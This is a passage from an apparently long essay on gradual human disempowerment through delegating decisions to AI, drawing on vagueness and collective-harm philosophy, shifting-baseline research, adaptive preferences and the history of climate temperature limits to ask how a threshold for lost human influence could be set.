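The middle column of the table has no tipping point. When the delegated share is fixed, Huang and Vishnoi's model has a single stable level of skill for each share, and a slightly larger share means slightly less skill. The jump in the last column appears only because people delegate more as their own work falls behind the AI's. A hospital would break that feedback if it required its doctors to do half of their procedures unaided, whatever the results. The doctors might still lose skill, but a small initial difference would no longer determine whether they kept all of it or none.

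If real declines are smooth, someone has to choose the threshold because there is none to discover. However, a smooth decline would also be reversible along the same path. In the fixed-share version, raising the share from 50% to 90% cuts final skill from 0.33 to 0.05, and lowering it to 50% again eventually restores skill to 0.33. An assessor would need some other reason to call such a loss permanent.

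A tipping point would show where a decline in skill starts to sustain itself, but people would still have to decide how much the lost skill mattered. Crossing a sharp and irreversible tipping point in map-reading, for example, might do little harm. A smooth decline can still be catastrophic, since a skill level of 0.05 is close to nothing however gradually people reached it.

To test whether the decline is smooth or has a tipping point, researchers could follow people who start with similar skills and delegation habits, and give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks should be random because people who choose their own may keep only those they are good at. If there is a tipping point, some people who start close together should end up far apart, whereas in a smooth decline those who delegate similar amounts should stay close.

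## When no single step makes a noticeable difference

If a decline turns out to be smooth, people will object to any threshold on the grounds that one more step could hardly matter. Philosophers have studied this objection as a puzzle about vague words and as a puzzle about what to do when harm comes in very small pieces.

### The argument that delegation never becomes a catastrophe

Suppose a government hands its decisions to AI systems in 200 equal steps. Each step covers another 0.5% of its decisions, which it picks at random so that no step contains all the important ones. Suppose also that there is no tipping point, and that after the last step nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back. Someone could argue:

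1. With nothing delegated, the situation is acceptable.
2. If the situation is acceptable after some number of steps, one more step doesn't make it catastrophic.
3. So the situation is acceptable after all 200 steps.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that there are no heaps. The delegation argument also works in reverse. If 200 steps are catastrophic and taking back one step never makes a catastrophe acceptable, then delegating nothing is catastrophic too. So the argument can't be a reason to delegate more, but it is still hard to say what is wrong with it. The three main theories of vagueness give different answers.

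On one theory, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, premise 2 is false. Some particular step, perhaps the 113th, turns an acceptable situation into a catastrophic one, although nobody could find out which. An official setting a limit should then leave a margin, as she would for any other danger whose location is unknown. If she thinks the boundary is equally likely to be any step from the 81st to the 140th, a limit of 90 steps has a one-in-six chance of being too high.

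On another theory, "catastrophic" has many reasonable precise meanings, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose each meaning puts the first catastrophic step somewhere from the 81st to the 140th. Premise 2 is then false on every meaning, although no particular step is the first catastrophic one on all of them. That range contains no single correct boundary for the official to miss. She can say with certainty only that 80 steps are acceptable and 140 are catastrophic, so she might stop further delegation at 80 and declare a catastrophe only at 140.

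On the third theory, truth comes in degrees. "The situation is acceptable" might be completely true up to 80 steps, then become gradually less true until it is completely false at 140. Premise 2 is then at least 98% true at every step, which explains why it is so convincing, but the small shortfalls add up over 60 steps. This theory suits rules that tighten gradually, for example by requiring public reports at 90 steps and independent audits at 110. But a ban on further delegation has to start at a particular step, so the official would still have to choose what degree of truth triggers it.

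None of these theories gives the number. The range of doubtful cases also has vague ends, since nobody could say why it begins at the 81st step and not the 82nd. The same is true of α, the fraction of value in Greaves's definition. But the sorites argument fails on all three theories, so the lack of an obvious boundary is no reason not to set a limit.

### Harmless torturers and the self-torturer

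In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which vagueness about harm seems to excuse everybody. A thousand torturers each turn the dial of an electric shock machine up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference that any one notch makes, but ends up in excruciating pain. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without their one notch. If a thousand public offices each automated one procedure, each office could say something similar.

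Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why an act belongs to that set if it makes no difference to the harm. She also considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people share responsibility for what they intend to do together. His view might apply to the torturers, but not to offices that each automate for their own reasons. Those offices could still work together to prevent the harm, for example by agreeing on a limit.

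*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case with only one person, who wears a device that gives a constant electric shock. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the wearer can try out different settings and then choose whether to go up by one, but they can never permanently lower the setting. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman) discusses a version in which each increase earns the wearer $100,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so going up always seems to bring money without added pain. But by the top setting the wearer has $100 million and unbearable pain, and would gladly give back all the money, and even pay extra, to return to 0.

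The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, but prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences are circular, though each one seems reasonable. The weekly trials remind the self-torturer what life was like without pain, which people sometimes forget when conditions change slowly.

The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou and others have noticed that environmental damage closely resembles this puzzle. A drive for fun brings some pleasure and does no noticeable harm, and the same is true of the next one. Andreou argues that a single person, or a group that acts as one, can do serious damage by following preferences that are well informed and easy to understand. So she thinks environmental damage can happen without the conflicts of interest people often blame for it, in which each polluter gains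 by harming everyone else.

This matters for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute largely to competition. If Andreou is right, a world government with no rivals could still end up, through gradual delegation, in a situation it would have strongly preferred to avoid. Ending the competition would remove one cause of disempowerment but might not prevent it.

### When one unknown step does the harm

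Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that in every such case some act must make a difference. He begins with cases that have a trigger, such as a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer, so on average each purchase causes one chicken to suffer.

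The same reasoning applies to delegation if one unknown step out of the 200 triggers a loss of 1,000 units and every step brings a gain of 1. The expected value of taking a step is

(1/200) × (1 − 1,000) + (199/200) × 1 = −4.

Each step has an expected loss of 5 and a gain of only 1, so it isn't worth taking, even though 199 of the 200 steps do no harm.

This calculation is a good answer to an official who says the next step will almost certainly be harmless, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to stop. With a gain of 1 per step, even the first step isn't worth taking, while with a gain of 6, all 200 are, since they bring 1,200 in total and lose 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman make a similar complaint about smoking. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure, standard decision theory allows a person with stable preferences to either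 always or never smoke. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems rational.

Stopping partway can make sense if people would notice the trigger. After 100 harmless steps, the trigger must be one of the remaining 100, so the expected loss from the next step is 10, up from 5 for the first. A gain of 8 per step would then no longer be enough to justify continuing. But a point of no return might pass unnoticed, and then the lack of visible harm after 100 steps would be no evidence that the trigger still lay ahead.

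In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises another problem. Ms Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, while Ms Green lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If a trip by each produces the same emissions and enjoyment, the two trips have the same expected value, so by that calculation either both are wrong or neither is. Similarly, the calculation doesn't distinguish an office automating its first procedure from one automating its 150th. A limit on how much each office may delegate would treat them differently, which seems fairer.

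Whether one act makes a difference also depends on what everyone else does. In Kagan's example, if customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates. He would have ordered two if they had bought 66, so none of the 67 customers made a difference. Budolfson (2018) rejects Kagan's general answer in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. One of his arguments, which *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses, is that supply chains have buffers, and knowing about them can make us confident that one purchase won't trigger anything. The expected harm of buying one more chicken is then much lower than the average harm per purchase.

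An office could use the same excuse if it knew that other offices would delegate enough to pass the trigger anyway, but a legislature could not, because it decides how much the offices may delegate in total.

### When no step seems to do the harm

Kagan's calculation fails if no step has any chance of doing harm. Each step then has an expected harm of zero and a gain of 1, so every step is worth taking. Yet the 200 steps together produce a gain of 200 and a loss of 1,000.

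We could try to avoid this by giving each step an equal share of the loss, which is again 5. Kagan rejects this method because a step's share of the result isn't the same as the difference it makes to the result. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each person's share is five lives. But if one of the five had instead saved one other life elsewhere, that person would have done more good, because the other four would still have saved all 25.

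Kagan's own answer is that cases with no harmful step can't exist, at least when the harm is pain. If someone asks the victim at each setting whether they are in pain, the answer is "no" at the lowest setting and "yes" at the highest. It must change somewhere in between, so Kagan concludes that at least one setting feels different from the one before. The change may be as slight as the victim reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. The victim might also be unable to detect it by comparing neighbouring settings directly. For example, setting 66 might feel the same as setting 0 and setting 67 might not, even though the victim can't tell 66 from 67.

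Nefsky disagreed in a reply to Kagan the same year. As she summarises it in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), an act sometimes has no chance of making a difference. A small change in the cause of a harm need not change the harm. For example, one person's emissions might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making the effects of sea-level rise any worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman make a related point about an argument much like Kagan's. The self-torturer may care only about how the shock feels now, and even if they would describe two settings slightly differently on other occasions, that doesn't prove they feel any difference now.

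*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the calculation by arguing that either many acts each do a little harm or a few acts trigger a lot, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. The arithmetic supports this if the amount of loss is definite after every step. The loss rises from 0 to 1,000 over 200 steps, so the changes average 5 and can't all be zero. Nefsky's cases are therefore possible only if the amount of loss is sometimes indefinite, which again raises the question of how to understand vagueness. Kagan says in a footnote that his argument doesn't solve the sorites. It shows that some grain of sand makes a perceptible difference, but not that any grain turns a pile into a heap.

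The expected cost of a step depends on how the harm comes about:

| How 200 steps lose 1,000 units | Expected cost of one step | Is a gain of 1 enough to justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown step triggers the whole loss | 5 | No |
| Each step causes an equal part of the loss | 5 | No |
| No step makes any difference that matters | 0 | Yes for each step, though all 200 together lose 800 overall |
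| Other offices will pass the trigger anyway | 0 for one office | Yes for that office, but not for a legislature deciding the total |

Human influence probably fits the equal-parts case better than pain does. Kagan doubts that pain can get worse imperceptibly, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He is more open to imperceptible losses of things that matter for other reasons, and influence is one of them. A town's residents can lose some of their say over planning without feeling anything. Not every step has to reduce their influence, since the town might automate one more parking fine and leave them with as much say as before. But if nobody notices a step, that is very weak evidence that it didn't reduce their influence.

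### Permission to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer's preferences are ordinary and that the mistake is to judge each choice only by itself. The self-torturer has two "vague projects", living without much pain and making enough money. Writing a book is also a vague project. No particular minute at the desk is necessary, but an author who always reads one more newspaper article will never finish the book.

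A vague project requires a person to do enough of the right things over time. It also permits them to do one of those things even when something else would be slightly better at that moment. The self-torturer may therefore stop at any setting with an acceptable amount of pain and money, and must stop at one of them. If they continue to the highest setting, they have acted irrationally over the whole series, though no single choice was irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

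This answer still allows people to accept a small harm when they face only a single choice. A man with mild back pain should accept $100,000 for one injection that makes it imperceptibly worse. But he would be allowed to refuse if scientists all around his university were offering similar deals.

For delegation, this would mean that officials could refuse the next step without proving that it was harmful. At present, an official who opposes the 90th step would probably have to explain what was wrong with that particular step, and there may be nothing wrong with it. But being allowed to stop helps only if somebody does stop. The self-torturer makes every choice and lives with the result, whereas each elected government could go a few steps further and leave its successor to stop.

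Two objections concern the idea of a vague project. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so that less pain is simply better and there is no vague level of success to reach. This seems true of many losses of influence too, but weighing each loss against its gain requires a measure of influence, and nobody has one yet. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case against standard decision theory fails if vague projects are merely instances of the sorites, and that they have not shown otherwise. If he is right, the government needs a way to handle vagueness rather than a new theory of rational choice.

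### A limit fixed in advance

The most practical answer is to choose a stopping point before starting and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a version of this, which Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but is tempted to go on when they get there. Bratman thinks they should ask what would happen if they abandoned the plan. They could reasonably expect to end up at 1,000, because they would have little reason to keep to any later plan either. They would regret that, so they should stop at 25.

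Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why the self-torturer couldn't stop at 26 instead. The self-torturer would be $100,000 richer, with pain they couldn't distinguish from the pain they had planned for, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. The same objection applies to Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion of choosing the stopping point at random within a safe range. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers both the plan-based answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer incomplete.

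Their objection is convincing for one person with good self-control, but much less so for a government. Ministers who allow a 61st step can't bind the ministers who will decide on the 62nd, and companies that gain from delegation will ask for more each time. Delegation may also weaken the offices that are meant to enforce the limit.

A small chance of a slide is enough to make the limit worth keeping. Suppose the limit is 60 steps, each further step gains 1, and the loss of 1,000 happens only if delegation reaches 200. If the government takes one extra step and stops, it gains 1. If that step leads to all 140 remaining steps, it gains 140 but loses 1,000, for a net loss of 860. The extra step is therefore not worth taking if the chance of a slide is more than about 1 in 860, even if the 61st step does no harm in itself, because the danger comes from showing that people can ignore the limit.

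Stopping at 60 will still look irrational at the time. An adviser could tell the minister, perhaps correctly, that one more step would save money and hurt nobody. But the adviser could say the same after 59 steps or 61, so this is no reason to choose one limit over another. Climate limits have the same problem. According to the University of Reading article, the reasons for choosing roughly the usual numbers are often too vague to rule out a small increase. They may still be good reasons for having a limit in that region.

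New evidence is a better reason to move the limit. If drills showed that staff could take back automated work much more easily than expected, the government might reasonably raise the limit from 60 to 80. A rule could therefore require anyone proposing a change to give a reason that wouldn't support another increase equally well. Without some way to change the limit, a bad first guess could last for decades.

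An arbitrary limit can also be set too low. If 100 steps would have been safe, stopping at 60 gives up 40 units of gain. That is small compared with a loss of 1,000, but it would matter more if the later steps included, say, medical tools that saved many lives.

The government could also approve delegation in larger pieces, such as five blocks of 40 steps, so that nobody could say a block was too small to matter. If the loss were equal at each step, each block would bring a gain of 40 and a loss of 200. Kagan's example of settings 66 and 67 suggests comparing the situation after each block with the one before any delegation, because a difference that is invisible between neighbouring states may be noticeable in comparison with an earlier one. Officials could still avoid the rule by splitting a block into small projects, so the rule would have to count everything delegated since a fixed starting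 date.

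## When people stop noticing the loss or come to accept it

A rule that compares the present with the time before any delegation works only if somebody knows what that time was like. If people forget, or never knew, their standard falls along with the thing they are judging. People may also know what they have lost and no longer want it back. These problems need different remedies, because better records would help only with the first. Records could show a young resident that people once talked councillors out of decisions, but they wouldn't help with an older resident who remembers the council meetings and is glad to be rid of them.

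### Shifting baselines

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that fisheries scientists tend to treat the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal, and measure later declines from there. The next generation starts work when stocks are smaller, and treats those smaller stocks as normal. If a stock falls by 30% during each of three successive careers, each generation correctly reports a 30% loss, but by the end 66% of the original stock is gone.

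Researchers distinguish generational amnesia, in which younger people don't know what things were like before their time, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves. *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* gives an example of the generational kind. Novice fishers named an average of 2.5 commercial species that had become depleted, experienced fishers named 3.7, and veterans named 5.4. The novices had started later and seen less of the decline, so they could name fewer species without having forgotten any. However, experience explained only about 17% of the variation in these counts.

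People can also come to believe that a lost species was never there. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach nets at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil said that one kind of shark was overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Similarly, someone who has never met an official with the power to change a decision might assume that officials never had that power.

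Fishers' memories could be wrong, so it helps to check memories against records. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* did this with a large online survey in which people ranked ten British bird species by how common they were at the time and when the participant was 18. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that all age groups had similar views of the present, but older people's memories of their youth matched the biological data better. A few people also showed personal amnesia. Younger people did worse even though they were recalling a more recent time, so the difference may partly be that they knew less about birds.

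The syndrome isn't universal. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* looked for it among environmental managers and found that their experience had no significant effect on how common they thought birds were or should be. Any effect that a larger sample might have revealed would have been too small to matter much in practice. For one of the six species, the study found signs of a "lifting" baseline, in which people forget past conditions and so overlook an improvement rather than a loss. Managers may be less prone to the syndrome because their work gives them access to bird counts. If so, institutions that keep good records might resist it even when the public does not.

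### How quickly people stop remarking on a change

Baselines can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted weather tweets and compared the temperature with that week's local average in 1981–1990. Because temperatures had changed more in some places than others since then, they could compare reactions to the same unusual temperature where it was new and where it had become familiar.

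People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold. But in places where such weeks had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, the extra tweets disappeared. The effect of unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and that the most recent of those years count most.

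People might have stopped remarking on unusual temperatures because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so people apparently still disliked the temperatures they no longer remarked on. A fall in complaints about AI decisions would therefore be poor evidence that people had stopped suffering from those decisions.

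The study counts tweets, and people can notice something without tweeting about it. It also covers only average temperatures, and storms or floods may stay remarkable for longer. A slow loss of influence seems more like a rise in average temperature than a flood, but no comparable study has measured how quickly people get used to losing influence.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to climate projections with high emissions. In these projections, the United States becomes much hotter over this century relative to 1981–2010, but temperatures stay only slightly above the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years seem cooler than expected.

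This happens because a moving baseline measures the speed of a change rather than its total size. Suppose an index of human influence starts at 100 and falls by 1 point a year, and people compare each year with the average of the period from two to eight years before:

| Year | Index | Loss from the fixed baseline | Loss from the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
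| 60 | 40 | 60 | 5 |

If the decline stopped in year 60, the apparent loss would shrink to zero by year 68, even though 60 points had been permanently lost. A threshold for human influence therefore needs a fixed baseline, as does a threshold for expected value. A moving baseline is still useful as a warning, because it shows when a decline is speeding up.

### Turning a slope into a step

How data is presented also affects whether people notice a slow change. In the experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), people saw a graph of either a fictional town's winter temperatures or whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake data thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. Results were similar with real data.

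Across 799 participants, the lake group's ratings were higher than the temperature group's by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This is a modest effect. A random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual.

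An office could use this by publishing whether it passed or failed each drill without AI, alongside its error rate. That might get more attention, but using the apparent step to date a catastrophe would be risky. If the pass mark were 5% errors, the result would switch from "pass" to "fail" when the rate rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, and readers might agree on the date of a turning point that never happened. The participants also saw many years of data at once, which is different from living through those years. *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves it to later work to test whether such graphs lead people to act.

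### When people want less

None of this helps if people see the loss and don't mind. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he is sure he can't have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him. Yet keeping them from him does him no harm if all that matters is whether people get what they want. Elster calls preferences like the fox's, which people form by adjusting to what is possible, "adaptive preferences".

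LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, compares several accounts of adaptive preferences. Elster defines them by the process that forms them, which is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with how they affect measures of wellbeing. Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can score highly on happiness if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen therefore prefers to assess people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

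The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took up the subject in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), part of a symposium on Sen's work. She has her own list of central capabilities. According to Robeyns, Nussbaum counts a preference as adaptive if someone doesn't want an item on that list because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. Habit and ignorance would be the most likely causes in a slow loss to AI, which may involve no oppressor.

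Surveys of satisfaction can't settle whether people have lost influence, partly because people adapt to losing it. Suppose 85% of benefit claimants are satisfied with automated decisions in 2030, and 85% are still satisfied in 2045, when none of them can reach a human official. The service may be excellent, or people may have stopped expecting anyone to listen. If claimants would give the same answers in both cases, the survey can't show which is true. A sharp fall in satisfaction would be more informative, because adaptation is more likely to hide a loss than to create the appearance of one.

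### People who delegate gladly

One objection to treating contentment as a sign of loss is that people may hand decisions to AI freely, after careful thought, and be right to. For example, a woman might sensibly let an AI system manage her pension and paperwork so that she can spend more time with her grandchildren. Calling her contentment a symptom of disempowerment would be patronising. It would also make the theory of disempowerment impossible to refute, because contentment would count as evidence of an even deeper loss than complaints would.

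Even preferences that really are adaptive can be reasonable. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences philosophers have dismissed as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of the preference separates these from the bad ones. For example, a musician who gives up hope of fame and comes to love teaching may later be glad of the change.

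Outsiders who look for adaptive preferences also make predictable mistakes. Robeyns cites three that the philosopher Serene Khader warns about, and each could easily happen with AI:

- **Mistaking a constraint for a state of mind.** A caseworker who accepts every AI recommendation may simply have no time to do anything else.
- **Missing a trade-off.** The grandmother gave up some control over her money to get something she valued more.
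- **Failing to recognise an unfamiliar good life.** People who grow up with AI advisers may deliberate with them in ways that an older assessor mistakes for obedience.

Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences are real, but she quotes the development researcher David Clark's view that the evidence gives the argument "only … limited support". An assessor should therefore start by assuming that people mean what they say.

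The objection is strong, but it mostly concerns whether people are irrational, and a loss can be real even if people respond to it rationally. A prisoner who learns to enjoy reading has adapted well but is still in prison. People who have thought carefully about delegating and can still take the decisions back have kept their influence, so there is no loss. If they can't take the decisions back, their contentment may affect how bad the loss is, but not whether it happened.

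A change that most people consent to can also take options away from people who don't. If 90% of a bank's customers gladly switch to an AI system and the bank then closes its branches, the other 10% lose the option of talking to a person without having agreed to anything. Their children may never have that option. Even if the first generation chose freely, the second could form its preferences around the options that remain.

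The hardest case is a desired dystopia, in Ord's sense, that a well-informed population has freely voted for. To call this a catastrophe, an assessor would have to appeal to the value of self-government itself or to the interests of people not yet born, because there is no fault in how people formed their preferences.

### Telling the cases apart

Khader, whom Robeyns quotes, defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and we think the person wouldn't have formed it in better conditions. This definition requires some view of what flourishing is, which Khader deliberately keeps minimal. People would dispute whether flourishing includes having a say in how one is governed.

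Some of the evidence can be collected without settling that dispute:

| Question | How to check | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How did the preference arise? | See whether people came to want the AI before or after the alternative disappeared | People may come to like something late for good reasons |
| Did people know of alternatives? | Ask them to describe how else the decision could be made, and what that would cost | They may know about an alternative but never have experienced it |
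| Do they endorse the preference on reflection? | Tell them how it arose and ask again | Their only source of advice may be the system in question |
| Does it survive the return of alternatives? | Give them back a real choice for long enough to use it | People out of practice may find the old way unpleasant at first |

Researchers can look for patterns in large groups that individuals can't see in themselves. Tania Burchardt did this with a study that followed British people born in 1970. According to Robeyns, she found that their aspirations depended on their social background, and that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in education chose to do so. Researchers could also compare otherwise similar people who grew up with and without human officials to appeal to. If those who grew up without them cared much less about having them, that would suggest adaptation,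 but it wouldn't show which group was right.

The most convincing way to test whether people are satisfied with an AI system is to give them back the alternative it replaced. The benefits office could pick 1,000 satisfied claimants at random, give each a human caseworker with the time and authority to change decisions, and after a year let them choose between the caseworker and the AI. If 800 went back to the AI, their satisfaction was probably genuine, but if only 300 did, the satisfaction reported in the earlier survey was mostly due to the lack of an alternative.

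But people often prefer whatever they are used to, so the office should also try the reverse, moving claimants from caseworkers to the AI for a year. If both groups ended up preferring what they had used most recently, neither preference would be good evidence of which is better. Some losses also can't be tested this way, because nobody can restore a country's working legislature for a year to see whether people prefer it.

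### Preparing before people forget

Someone has to record the baseline while it still exists. Later readers will need the figures, an explanation of how each one was calculated, and an account of what people could actually do. For example, a city could record how many objections residents filed to planning decisions last year and how many decisions they got changed, and keep the case files.

The record should include memories too. In the Mediterranean study, 12 depleted fish species were mentioned only by veterans and 2 only by novices. Pauly complains in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal. Interviews with judges, caseworkers and editors who worked before AI would also be anecdotal, but in forty years nobody will be able to conduct them.

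The operator of the AI systems shouldn't be the only one keeping records. The work on frozen lakes began partly with a Princeton undergraduate who searched newspaper archives and talked to long-term residents to find out how often people used to skate on the local lake. The newspapers had no reason to exaggerate the ice, but a supplier whose contract depends on showing that claimants are well served has a reason to change how it counts complaints. An independent archive could hold copies of the original data and keep calculating the old measure after an agency adopts a new one.

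Groups that keep the old practice would preserve more than an archive can. For example, a few courts that still decide cases without AI would maintain the skill and let people see the alternative working. If all these courts were volunteers, they would make a poor comparison, because they might be unusually good at the work or unusually hostile to AI. Choosing some of the courts at random would help, but some people would then get a slower service for the sake of the evidence. That is easier to justify if those people can opt out.

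### The case against freezing a baseline

Any date chosen for a baseline may come after much of the damage. The writer George Monbiot argues in the Oceana conversation that British conservation protects a landscape that sheep farming has stripped of most of its wildlife. A baseline for epistemic health could have the same problem. In an international test of adult literacy, the share of Americans scoring at the lowest levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, so a baseline set in 2026 might treat a recent low as normal.

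Some earlier arrangements also deserved to end. American loan officers in the 1950s had wide discretion over who got a mortgage, and many used it to refuse Black applicants. An index that only counted decisions made by people would have recorded the end of that discretion as a loss. Future generations may think that powers officials, employers or parents have now should end too, and they would be right to resent a rule that held them to the preferences of 2026.

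These are good arguments against using the past as a target, but not against remembering it. A legislature can keep a permanent record of what people could do in 2026 without deciding how much of it is worth keeping. It can then drop an item from the index, provided it gives a reason and the archive keeps publishing the old version. A good reason would be that people got something better in exchange, such as a right of appeal in place of an official's favour. It wouldn't be enough that nobody complains any more, because people could also stop complaining after a terrible loss.

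## How climate policy set limits for a gradual danger

Global warming also builds up over decades without a single defining event. Yet almost every government has agreed to limit it to 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and preferably to 1.5 °C. These limits are the obvious model for a threshold on human influence. Governments chose both, partly on scientific evidence and partly on what seemed achievable, although people often assume that scientists discovered them.

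### From a phrase to a number

The United Nations' 1992 climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it doesn't define how much human interference is dangerous. A critic of the 2 °C limit, who was in the room for most of the drafting, recalls in *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) that the text was carefully written to avoid focusing diplomats on a single number.

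Researchers had already proposed several temperature limits. Otto and Held (2022), in *Targets in International Climate Policy*, trace the idea to the economist William Nordhaus, who observed in 1975 that warming of 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. In 1987, German societies of physicists and meteorologists used the narrower range since the last ice age to argue for a limit of 1.5 °C. The Stockholm Environment Institute suggested 2 °C in an early report but, according to Skeptical Science, warned that warming beyond 1 °C might already bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses".

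The German Advisory Council on Global Change derived a warming limit more explicitly in 1995. It took the lowest and highest global averages of the recent geological past, 10.4 °C in the last ice age and 16.1 °C in the warm period before it, and added a margin of 0.5 °C at each end. The pre-industrial average was 14.6 °C, so the range allowed 2 °C of warming. Otto and Held point out that the council never justified the margin. The limit would have been 1.5 °C with no margin and 2.5 °C with a margin of 1 °C.

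The European Union's governments adopted a 2 °C limit on warming in 1996. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 instead set emission cuts for rich countries. Diplomats settled these by bargaining, and it was clear at the time that the cuts could not stabilise the climate. The 2 °C limit returned in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, although more than two thirds of the convention's members objected to it and wanted 1.5 °C, according to *1.5°C or 2°C* (Tschakert, 2015). In Paris in 2015, under pressure from small island states, governments put both numbers into a treaty, agreeing to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. This came 23 years after the climate convention called for preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate.

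### What was science and what was judgement

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) write in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment has ever defended 2 °C as a safe level of warming. They describe the target as a political consensus about what policymakers thought was both achievable and tolerable, and compare it to agreeing on a single speed limit for all roads. Crash statistics are relevant to choosing a speed limit, but people still have to judge how many deaths to accept for faster travel.

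The evidence on heat also shows no clear point at which to set a limit. The number of very hot days rises about sixfold with 1 °C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2 °C. This is a strong reason to prefer 1 °C, but the harm increases throughout that range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has found high risks above 2 °C, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend a limit.

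In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) give science more of the credit, arguing that the target reflects current understanding of the risks to the whole climate system. However, Schellnhuber, who sat on the German council, had himself called 2 °C a compromise between what was desirable and what was feasible. The two views are closer than they sound, because science gave good reasons to set a limit in this range and governments chose the exact numbers.

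Science did more to settle what to measure. Knutti and colleagues think a good target quantity should be clearly related to the goal, accurately measurable, easy to communicate and something people can understand their own effect on. They considered several alternatives to temperature, including sea level, which is a poor guide to other harms because it would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures stabilised. The climate scientists' site RealClimate explains that a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations would be worse than one on temperature. Estimates of how much warming a given concentration causes vary by a factor of three, so governments might have to reopen negotiations whenever the estimate changed.

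A temperature limit is hard to act on, though, because people can control the temperature only indirectly, through their emissions. Niklas Höhne, a policy adviser whom Otto and Held interviewed, complained that no one knows what they have to do to comply with 2 °C, whereas everyone can understand a target of zero emissions.

### The search for physical thresholds

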